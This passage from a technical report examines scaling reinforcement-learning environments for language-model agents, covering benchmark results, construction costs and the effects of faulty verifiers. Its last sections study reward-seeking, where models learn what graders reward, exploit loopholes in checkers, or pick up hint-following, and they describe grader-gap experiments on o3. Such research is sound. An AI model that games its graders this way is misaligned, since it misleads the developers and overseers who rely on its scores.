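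From there, training works much as it does for puzzles, by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same request. But each score now covers a long chain of actions, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The check also misses actions that are later undone, so an agent that deleted a conversation and then restored it would get the same score as one that never touched it.

### From 10 environments to 526

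Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) covered the widest range of environment counts in *Agent World Model*. They used a language model to generate 1,000 environments. Each is a small application for an everyday activity such as shopping, travel or finance, with its own database and about 35 tools. They then used RL to train Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of these environments, with 3,315 tasks in total.

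In the scaling test, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark performance degraded severely after training on 10 environments, improved substantially with 100, and improved further with 526.

The failure with 10 environments may be due as much to repeated tasks as to a lack of variety. The main run lasted up to 96 steps with 64 tasks per step, or 6,144 in total. With an average of about six tasks per environment, ten environments would supply only 63 different tasks. If the small run was equally long, the model practised each task almost 100 times, compared with fewer than two times with the full set. Tan and colleagues found that models could see the same maths problems 25 times without harm but overfitted at 100. A run on ten environments with several hundred tasks in each would show which explanation is right.

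The next table shows results for the full set of 526. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools.

| Model | BFCLv3, before → after | τ²-bench, before → after | MCP-Universe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.92 → 64.50 | 15.83 → 22.57 | 6.15 → 6.70 |
| 8B | 53.83 → 65.94 | 26.44 → 33.45 | 6.70 → 11.17 |
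| 14B | 61.25 → 70.18 | 36.69 → 39.03 | 8.38 → 12.29 |

Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 came from easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks needing the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on tasks needing the most.

A second team got much less encouraging results from the same trained models. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the published 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions on four benchmarks. The smaller model gained 7.25 points on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 but less than one point on single calls, and its τ²-bench score fell from 25.25 to 22.37. The larger model's overall average fell slightly, from 29.23 before training to 28.65 after.

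The difference probably comes from how the models called their tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues made every model use two general commands, one to list the available tools and one to call them. This way, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 61 to 64 on BFCLv3's two main categories of simpler calls. In the other team's tests, it scored 85 on single calls. So a good part of the gain Wang, Xu and colleagues reported may have come from the model getting used to an unfamiliar way of calling tools. The other team had an interest in the outcome because it was promoting a rival system, but its set-up gave the untrained model a fairer starting score.

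Training choices also mattered about as much as having the environments. With the same 526 environments, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.50 on BFCLv3 when each decision used only recent turns, but 55.35, barely above its starting score, when it trained on the whole history.

### Are the last environments worth less?

Xu, Wang and colleagues used a smaller collection of 85 environments with 842 tools. They trained first with SFT on 1,622 example conversations, then with RL on another 953. The table gives scores on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 with all 85 environments.

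| Model | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75 | 18.33 | 23.25 | 28.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.50 | 41.38 | 44.25 | 48.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.25 | 44.35 | 46.50 | 49.00 |

They repeated the two-stage training with random sets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores rose with the number of environments for all three models, and going from 50 to 75 raised them more than going from 75 to 85. They describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that the later environments overlapped more with earlier ones.

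The two steps are not the same size, however. The first adds 25 environments and the second adds 10. If every doubling of the collection added the same number of points, the second step would still add only about 31 per cent as much as the first:

log(85 ÷ 75) ÷ log(75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.31

We would therefore expect a smaller final gain even if the environments were all equally novel. The range is also very narrow, less than one doubling from end to end. And the smaller sets probably supplied fewer example conversations, which matters because SFT accounts for more than half of the total gain at every model size. We can't tell from this evidence whether the collection was close to exhausted.

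The same results do allow a rough comparison between environment libraries of very different sizes. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with RL alone, one team on 85 environments and the other on 526. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested all four resulting models. VitaBench, in the last column, simulates requests to delivery, shop and travel services.

| Model and training | BFCLv3, single call | BFCLv3, multi-turn | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
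|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 85 environments | 85.26 | 41.38 | 24.83 | 12.74 |
| 4B, 526 environments | 85.97 | 40.75 | 22.37 | 11.67 |
| 8B, 85 environments | 84.42 | 44.35 | 29.08 | 17.00 |
| 8B, 526 environments | 84.80 | 42.25 | 28.42 | 16.48 |

The library with six times as many environments did not produce a better agent, which suggests that the number of environments is a poor way to compare different teams' libraries. This doesn't show that extra environments are useless, because the margins are small and the libraries differ in their tasks, rewards and training settings.

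### Variety against volume

*CUA-Gym* comes closest to separating the number of environments from the amount of data. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token:

| Run | Environments | Training examples | Examples per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Mid | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
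| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

They tested each copy on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Going from 10 environments to 80 with the same number of examples improved scores modestly. Doubling the number of examples at 80 environments improved them substantially more.

The researchers conclude that more data cannot substitute for variety, but they didn't train a fourth copy on 6,000 examples from 10 environments, which would have tested this. If that copy had matched the broad run, the extra environments would have been unnecessary with that much data. If it had levelled off near the narrow run, their conclusion would be right, and variety would matter mainly because it lets a developer benefit from more data.

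Another reason not to apply the result directly to RL is that the copies learned by imitating successful attempts by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because repeating RL for each set would have cost too much. A model learns something from every example it imitates, whereas in RL a large collection probably has the advantage of taking longer to run out of tasks of useful difficulty, so the experiment may understate how much variety helps RL. However, the copies were trained on mock websites and tested on desktop software, so even a modest gain required some transfer.

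A separate experiment in *CUA-Gym* did use RL, with 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks and otherwise identical settings. The runs on the two smaller sets levelled off not far above their starting scores. The run on the largest set scored highest and showed no sign of levelling off by the end of training. Having more tasks delayed the plateau, but the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of new applications from that of new tasks in familiar applications.

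### What kind of environment transfers?

Training an agent in a single environment can make it worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the other three. WebShop is an online shop, Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, ALFWorld is a set of household chores, and SciWorld is a laboratory. They first gave the model brief SFT because it almost never succeeded in SciWorld and could not start learning there from RL alone.

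| Trained on | Average length of what the model sees (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Change on the trained environment | Average change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores on untrained environments fell. This differs from the results on reasoning, where models often improved at maths or programming after training on something else. Written reasoning problems may share more with one another than these environments do. The starting model may matter too, since other training can easily disturb a skill that the model barely has.

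The two environments that did the least damage combined long descriptions with long plans, so Liu, Guan and colleagues propose looking for these properties. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than ALFWorld, a household simulation. The losses also don't seem to come simply from models forgetting more when they learn more. ALFWorld did bring both the largest gain and the largest losses, but when the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until its gain reached 68.4 points, the model still ranked ahead of those trained on WebShop and ALFWorld.

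The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish which properties matter, so they also changed one property directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the model saw, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. Before any RL, the model's average score on the three environments other than WebShop was 18.0. Training on WebShop lowered it to 13.3 without the added text, but only to 17.7 with it. The added text helped much less with ALFWorld and Sokoban, by a little over one point each.

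A simpler explanation for that pattern than the amount of information is that unpredictable details stop a model from relying on the fixed layout of one environment, much as random moves made game agents less able to replay a memorised route. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of new environments by varying existing ones. If the amount of information were what mattered, ALFWorld should have benefited most, because it shows the model only half as much text as WebShop.

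### What developers of large models have published

DeepSeek's report on a model of 671 billion parameters, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives unusually specific numbers. Its RL for agents used about 85,000 tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real code repositories |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebook |
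| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 generated environments |

The generated environments therefore supplied only about 5 per cent of the tasks. The total number of environments depends on what counts as one. DeepSeek's researchers also refer to tens of thousands of software-repair environments, one for each problem they took from a public repository. A strict definition might treat many of these as different tasks with the same tools.

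In the report's one experiment on the kind of environment, the researchers trained the SFT model with RL on the generated general tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and two other tool-use tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose agent RL covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that, even at this size, an agent needs some practice outside search and programming to get better at general tool use. It doesn't show how many environments that takes, because the experiment compared kinds of environment, not numbers of them, and the two models' training differed in other ways.

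The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes scaling both the variety of environments and the compute for a model of 309 billion parameters, but the gains it plots are for compute. As RL on programming tasks continued, the model improved at those tasks and also at other agent work, maths and general reasoning. This supports training longer, at least on a collection as broad as Xiaomi's, which drew on software projects in eight programming languages. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at everything it wasn't being trained on.

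Wang, Lu and colleagues provide the clearest view of how the gains change with model size. They used their environments to train both the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and one with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before → after | WebArena, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 35B | 54.5 → 62.1 (+7.6) | 40.8 → 44.5 (+3.7) |
| 397B | 62.2 → 72.6 (+10.4) | 54.0 → 56.0 (+2.0) |

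The larger model gained more on the desktop tasks and less on WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites were not among the training applications. So this kind of training clearly still helps at a larger scale, but the gains may transfer less to applications outside the training set. With one run per model, these differences could be due to chance. The comparison of 10 and 80 environments used only the smaller model.

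None of these gains shows how much the number of environments contributed. A developer can be right to add environments, compute and better data all at once without knowing which helps most.

Closed models are even harder to learn from. In the *CUA-Gym* comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 78 on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of the 397-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can't connect these scores with environment scaling because benchmark results don't show how many environments each model trained in, how much it practiced in each, or what happened in runs with fewer environments.

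### Diminishing returns and larger models

Each new environment almost certainly adds less than the one before. The power law in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* flattens as environments accumulate. That alone is no reason to stop adding them, because each doubling of the collection might still bring steady gains, as happened with instruction tuning across hundreds of tasks. No agent experiment has yet established when a further doubling stops helping. *Agent World Model* still showed improvement at 526 environments, and the *EnvFactory* curve covers too short a range to show where the gains end.

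The harm from very narrow training seems most likely to carry over from small models to large ones, because its causes, repetition and reliance on the quirks of one environment, don't depend on a model being small. But large developers' collections of environments are rarely that narrow. These developers have to decide whether to go from thousands of environments to tens of thousands, and most controlled experiments on small models use far fewer.

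The value of a particular environment is less likely to carry over, because it depends on what the model can already do. The 4-billion-parameter model trained in *Agent World Model* never solved 27 per cent of its tasks, so it learned little from them. DeepSeek's generated tasks are difficult even for much larger models. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12 per cent and the best closed model tested solved 62 per cent. A small model might fail nearly all of these tasks and learn almost nothing, while most of the tasks that are useful to a small model could be too easy for a strong one. Ranking environments with a 4-billion-parameter model could therefore be misleading for a model a hundred times its size, even if both benefit equally from variety in general.

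## What does another environment cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Comparisons in GPU-hours leave out the cost of building environments, and including it can change which option is cheaper. RLVE used about 1,100 GPU-hours, compared with 3,600 for its baseline, but it also required writing 400 environments. At recent rental prices, the 2,500 GPU-hours saved are worth about $7,000, or $17 per environment, which pays for very little of an expert's time. The case for building environments therefore depends on how many models will train on them and whether a language model can write them reliably.

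### By hand or with a model

Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their environments by hand. In preliminary trials with leading language models, they found it hard to keep the quality high without human help. The main problems were ambiguous questions, generators that were slow or produced invalid or repetitive problems, and verifiers that couldn't handle the variety of answers a model might give. The models were also poor at designing environments in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as the Sudoku one. Models have become much better at programming since those trials.

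The *InternBootcamp* team wrote about 100 environments and had DeepSeek-R1 write more than 1,000 others from task descriptions. R1 tended to make the tasks too simple. In a test of 228 environments, its reasoning on the first attempt included phrases such as "to simplify" for 221 of them. The researchers sent each program back with feedback on whether it ran and whether its problems were varied enough, and by the third attempt such phrases appeared for only 74. The number of environments that could produce only a few different problems fell from 33 to 14.

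The team then had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each environment's problems, and dropped the environment if the model scored above 85 per cent or below 3 per cent. A very high score suggests an oversimplified task, and a score near zero suggests that the code marks correct answers wrong. The researchers inspected a sample by hand to see how well this worked:

| Test model's score | Semantically wrong | Oversimplified | No obvious errors |
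|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% (dropped) | 86.8% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 3% to 85% (kept) | 18.8% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Above 85% (dropped) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A semantically wrong environment runs without crashing but doesn't implement the task it describes. Nearly three in ten of the environments within the accepted band had one fault or the other. The filter also discarded some sound environments that may have been too hard for the test model, and a stronger model would need those.

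### Newer pipelines and their error rates

Later pipelines add more checks. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight environments for each of about 100 keywords. The same model reviewed the code and the questions, and the researchers removed any environment whose harder levels didn't lower the success rate. After these checks, 418 environments remained. Xu and colleagues got a similar yield for SCALER, which turned 4,973 programming problems into 2,739 environments.

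In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several independently written solvers vote on the right answer to each problem. Five reviewing agents then see only the question and write their own code to solve it, and at least three must reach the same answer as the vote. Of 100 candidate environments, 55 passed. Half of the failures came from programming errors, and most of the rest from problems that couldn't be solved. Each accepted environment cost $1.18 on average, including the cost of rejected attempts, and checking accounted for 88 per cent of that.

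Those environments appear useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 14.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 11.0 after the same number of steps on the 400 hand-written environments the pipeline started from. About half of the overall advantage remained when both runs used the same number of tokens. When each training set had only 236 problems, the advantage was 0.3 points in logic and 1.0 in maths. So the model-written environments were roughly as good as the hand-written ones, and perhaps a little better. The $1.18 doesn't include the cost of writing the original 400.

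Environments for agents can be just as cheap. *EnvScaler* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per tool-using environment, plus $0.06 for each scenario within it. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a total cost of $302.12 for 1,118 environments for agents that operate apps. About 17 per cent of those failed the pipeline's own check, but the researchers used them anyway to keep the set of tasks complete.

Passing a pipeline's own check doesn't prove that an environment works. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited 720 tasks in model-written web environments. In the raw environments, the internal checker wrongly marked tasks as feasible at a rate of 12.4 per cent. Extra verification and repair cut that rate to 2.3 per cent.

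Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote verifiers for mathematical counterexamples, and a human expert agreed with 97.7 per cent of 177 decisions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the harder task of writing verifiers for agent tasks. The models' verifiers rejected 79.2 to 96.3 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 per cent of valid ones. An agent can often complete a customer's request in several legitimate ways, whereas a counterexample only has to meet the stated conditions. In the cases Yin and colleagues examined closely, the verifiers had imposed requirements that weren't part of the task.

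Established benchmarks have faulty verifiers too. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their 267 original tasks, nearly all because of defects in the benchmarks' own checks. In an audit for *Veritas* (2026), 36 of 106 programming tasks with hand-written checks still gave full marks after the auditors removed part of a correct solution. Writing environments by hand therefore doesn't guarantee sound ones, and a fair comparison of methods would look at how many serious faults each leaves for the same money.

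### What a faulty verifier does to training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger may stop it from improving or ruin it.

For random errors, a simple formula gives the strength of the remaining training signal:

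J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

With a perfect verifier, J is 1. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, they push the model towards wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the VerifierBench comparison, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4 per cent of valid solutions and 5.4 per cent of invalid ones, so J is about 0.62. But that average is misleading, because most of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. Those verifiers are useless but fairly harmless, because testing them on a single known correct answer exposes the fault, and dynamic sampling discards the problems they grade.

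Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, reversing the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85 to 72.02, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent.

Exploitable verifier errors are much worse. When a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound verifier. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

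Adaptive difficulty creates a further problem, because RLVE raises an environment's difficulty only once the model reaches 90 per cent accuracy. If a verifier randomly rejected 15 per cent of correct answers, a model that had mastered the task would usually score about 85 per cent and tend to stay at the same level. About 93 per cent of its groups of 16 rollouts would still contain both successes and failures, so dynamic sampling would keep them. The environment would continue to use its full share of compute, although the model would learn nothing from it.

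One bad environment among hundreds supplies only a small part of the training. A loophole that many environments share is probably more dangerous. Shared loopholes seem more likely when one model writes all the verifiers from the same instructions.

### A worked budget

In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). RLVE's saving of 2,500 GPU-hours was worth $6,850 at the transaction price or $8,825 at the advertised price.

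If each environment takes two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour (both figures are guesses), the 400 environments would cost $80,000, about twelve times the saving at the lower price. Building them just to save GPU time on one small model would make no sense.

The two runs didn't produce the same gain, though, so cost per benchmark point is a better measure. The baseline spent about $9,900 on GPUs to gain 0.49 points, or $20,100 per point. RLVE spent about $3,000 on GPUs to gain 3.37 points, which comes to $24,600 per point when the assumed cost of building the environments is included. The two options therefore cost roughly the same per point if the developer trains one model, but the environments are clearly cheaper if it trains two, because it pays to build them only once.

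The table shows how the result changes with the building method and the number of models. It assumes that every model gains as much and saves as many GPU-hours as RLVE's did, and that model-written environments work as well as hand-written ones.

| Building method | Cost of 400 | Models needed for the GPU saving to cover it | Cost per point, 1 model | Cost per point, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
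| By hand, 30 minutes each | $20,000 | 3 | $6,800 | $1,500 |
| By hand, 2 hours each | $80,000 | 12 | $24,600 | $3,300 |
| By hand, 10 hours each | $400,000 | 59 | $119,600 | $12,800 |
| By a model at $1.18 each, plus 15 minutes of expert checking | $10,500 | 2 | $4,000 | $1,200 |

Even in the last row, human checking accounts for nearly all of the building cost. A developer who skipped it could build 400 environments for under $500, but would rely entirely on the automatic checks.

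The baseline's cost per point is unreliable because its gain was tiny. If it had gained one point, its cost would have been $9,900 per point, and environments that took two hours each would have had a lower cost per point only if their cost were spread over three models.

Building environments makes more financial sense for larger models, because a sorting environment costs the same to write whatever model trains on it, while the GPU bill grows with the model. If both runs needed 100 times as much compute, the saving would be $685,000, more than eight times the assumed building cost. This assumes the relative advantage holds at the larger size, which nobody has shown.

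Fixed datasets cost money to build too. Zeng and colleagues cite figures of about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours for building DeepMath-103K, the maths dataset in their second comparison. The dollar figure comes to about $1.34 per problem. It probably doesn't include the GPU time, since renting H100s for that many hours would cost about $348,000 at the October price. On the two-hour assumption, the 400 environments were considerably cheaper to build, and they can generate new problems indefinitely. Both collections are now public, though, so the cost of building them matters to developers who have already used what is freely available, not to those choosing between these two.

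### When to stop training and start building

The developer should spend the next dollar on whichever option adds more to the model's performance. For a proposed set of new environments, that means comparing

gain from further training ÷ cost of GPU time

with

gain from new environments ÷ (cost of GPU time + building cost ÷ number of models that will use them)

The answer changes as a fixed set saturates, because the same GPU-hour costs as much as before but adds less. The earlier illustration of the ScaleRL curve, in which a run makes half of its possible gain in 4,000 GPU-hours, shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the possible gain is 10 points and GPU time costs $2.74 an hour:

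| GPU-hours already spent | Gain from the next 1,000 | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.56 points | $4,900 |
| 16,000 | 0.095 points | $28,800 |
| 64,000 | 0.0085 points | $321,000 |

If new environments cost $24,600 per point, as in the two-hour example with one model, the developer should keep training on the old problems until about 15,000 GPU-hours and then build new environments. If ten models share the environments, the cost falls to $3,300 per point and the developer should switch at about 2,900 GPU-hours. The best time to switch may well be earlier, since new environments could also help a model more when it still has a lot to learn.

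New environments also have diminishing returns, so a developer following the rule would eventually stop building them. The developer should measure the gains from new environments and from extra RL compute on the tasks that matter.

Automatic construction changes the balance most. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 problems drawn from 25, 100 or 400 of their environments. Its scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, were 71.2, 69.9 and 75.2. Going from 25 to 400 environments added four points, and would cost about $440 at the $1.18 per environment that Liu, Wu and colleagues paid. The gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because some of the keywords used to create the environments came from BIG-Bench Hard itself, and the dip at 100 shows how much a single run can vary. At such prices, the building cost hardly affects the decision,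 and the developer's main concerns are whether the verifiers work and how much the model practices in each environment.

### Dividing the compute itself

A developer also has to divide the money spent on training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) split a fixed compute budget among generating rollouts, updating the model, and scoring the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on one maths dataset, using a lightweight method that updates only a small set of added weights.

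No single split of compute was best. With a 3-billion-parameter model and rewards from simple rules, the runs that earned the most reward used about 72 per cent of their compute for updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, that share fell to about 44 per cent, largely because the scoring model used part of the budget. Program-checked environments don't need a scoring model, so a developer who pays once for a good verifier has more compute left for training.

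Model size matters too, because a larger model uses more compute per token and so gets fewer rollouts and updates from the same budget. The best split also depended on whether Wilhelm and Kao judged a run by its training reward, its test accuracy or the quality of its reasoning.

These results are a weak guide to setting up a long run. The best test accuracies for the different kinds of reward ranged from 69.8 to 71.4 per cent on 500 problems, a spread smaller than the standard error of about two points. The runs also used only two rollouts per problem, compared with 16 in RLVE, so on average at least half of the groups would give no signal under right-or-wrong scoring. Because every run used the same 53,000 maths problems, the study can't show how much of a budget should go to new environments.

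## What else might a model learn from training on many environments?

Training on many environments could also teach a model to work out what its checkers reward, whether or not that is what the developer wants. This concern follows from the main argument for variety, that varied training makes shortcuts fail. A shortcut fails only if the environments differ in whatever it depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. More levels of that kind could not have corrected this, since running right worked in all of them.

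Sorting, Sudoku and integration have different rules, but in each a grader scores the answer and gives a reward. A habit of working out what the grader will accept could be useful in all three. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of their tests, a model was told to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

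*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to propose that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Separately, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait (any measurable tendency) more common during RL. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework in experiments across RL pipelines and models.

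### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

A formula from a separate study shows how RL can spread a trait that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a single training update:

change in trait level = covariance of ω and *s*

Here *s* is an answer's trait score, for example 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the average score. The weight ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the answers that became more likely tend to show the trait. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, but that term is zero for any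 trait visible in the text.

Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers include a guess about what the checker wants, and that those answers are correct more often than the rest. An update then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Answers | Share before | Correct | Average ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
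| With a guess about the checker | 20% | 70% | 1.04 | 20.8% |
| Without one | 80% | 45% | 0.99 | 79.2% |

The average of ω × *s* is 0.208. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.2, leaves a covariance of 0.008, so the trait becomes 0.8 percentage points more common in one update. This can happen even if the guesses didn't cause the correct answers. If the model guesses about the checker mostly when it is reasoning carefully, the guessing becomes more common along with the careful reasoning.

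Once a model has mastered a problem, further training on it stops reinforcing unwanted traits. New environments and rising difficulty delay mastery, so training reinforces both unwanted traits and sound reasoning for longer.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a very small model (0.5 billion parameters). They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The hints were right 10 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

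The researchers measured how far the model followed hints by comparing how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested that option and when the hint suggested a different wrong one. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured change.

So a model can learn a bad habit even from a checker that makes no mistakes. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so it helps a model that struggles with the arithmetic. A model that could reliably work out (36 + 22) × 6 would gain nothing from the hint, and the habit of following it would probably spread much less.

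The formula alone can't predict what would happen with a different set of environments, because a researcher has to run the update to find ω.

### What the number of environments changes

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a rule that does make predictions. For each batch of training, it estimates that

growth of a behaviour = constant × share of rollouts showing it × their mean advantage

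Growth here means the increase in the logarithm of the weight the model gives to a behaviour, so equal growth multiplies that weight by equal factors. The report compares predictions made before RL with the outcomes of 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency before RL helped predict the outcomes, but predictions were more accurate when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

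This rule suggests why a variety of environments might favour reward-seeking. For example, each environment might have its own trick, which appears in 20 per cent of answers there and is useless elsewhere, while a general habit of guessing what the checker wants appears in 1 per cent of answers everywhere. Here the tricks and the habit have the same mean advantage when they appear, and each batch covers all environments equally.

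| Environments | Share of the batch showing one particular trick | Share showing the general habit | Which grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | The trick, 20 times |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | The trick, 5 times |
| 16 | 1.25% | 1% | The trick, 1.25 times |
| 256 | 0.08% | 1% | The habit, 13 times |

The general habit catches up at 20 environments. Halving its starting share to 0.5 per cent would double that number to 40. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate by the end of training if there is enough extra diversity. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

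The starting share in real models may not be tiny. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. It detected awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

The table is also based on the assumption that practising the habit in one environment strengthens it fully in all the others. If only 5 per cent of the effect carried over, each trick would still grow faster than the habit at 256 environments, and the habit would catch up only at about 380. How much carries over has to be found by experiment, and it also determines whether sound reasoning transfers.

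### The same arithmetic favours sound reasoning

Problem-solving methods that work in every environment get the same benefit from variety. Suppose checking an answer against the conditions in the question appears in 20 per cent of answers in every environment, and has the same mean advantage as guessing about the checker. Checking then grows 20 times as fast as guessing, whether the model trains on one environment or on 256. Adding environments helps both general habits against narrow tricks, but doesn't change which of the two grows faster. The theory of strategy selection by Cheng, Huang and colleagues likewise doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

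RL may also make a model's most common successful approaches even more common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training with unreliable checkers. In this model, rewards that shift probability towards good answers also concentrate it on the good answers that are already common. This would favour sound reasoning if, when RL begins, models reason soundly more often than they guess what the checker will accept, as one would expect after SFT on worked solutions.

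Sound reasoning should also have a larger advantage, if the checkers work. A model earns extra reward by thinking about the checker only if the checker accepts something easier than a correct answer, or if the question doesn't make clear what form the answer should take. With a sound Sudoku verifier, for example, the model has little to gain from thinking about the checker.

Guessing about the checker can also lower reward when checkers vary. Because an update only moves probability among possible answers to the same problem, the overall change in a trait is the average of its changes across environments. Suppose that the habit gains 0.8 points per update, as in the earlier example, in one environment with a loophole, but falls by 0.1 points in each of nine sound environments because it distracts the model. The average change is −0.01, so the habit slowly becomes rarer. If two of the ten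 environments had loopholes, the average would be +0.08 and the habit would spread. A few faulty verifiers could outweigh many good ones, depending on how much the habit hurts performance elsewhere.

A model can also guess wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises that it is in a safety test about refusing dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction. In training, a mistake like that would lower its reward.

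Training with a verifier that accepts only correct answers may not remove reward-seeking from a model that already has it. A model trying to satisfy the verifier and a model trying to solve the problem will write the same answers and earn the same reward, so training favors neither. They will behave differently only where the verifier is faulty or absent.

### What longer training did to o3

Højmark and colleagues looked for this difference in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of undisclosed size. They took checkpoints from several stages of one capabilities-focused RL run that included no safety training. They then trained the checkpoints on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks written as if certain facts about graders were true. They used this method because asking a model whether it cares about its grader isn't reliable, and a model may distrust claims about the grader in its prompt.

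They made two copies of each checkpoint and taught them opposite facts. One test used two ways of building a list in Python, a one-line expression called a list comprehension and an ordinary for-loop. The last column of this example is invented:

| | What the grader rewards | What users prefer | Answers using comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Comprehensions | For-loops | 80% |
| Copy B | For-loops | Comprehensions | 30% |

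The difference, 50 points here, is the "grader gap". A model that followed the user would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the user and the grader would have a gap of about zero. Both copies read about both styles, so reading about comprehensions can't by itself produce a gap. Other versions set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation instead of the user.

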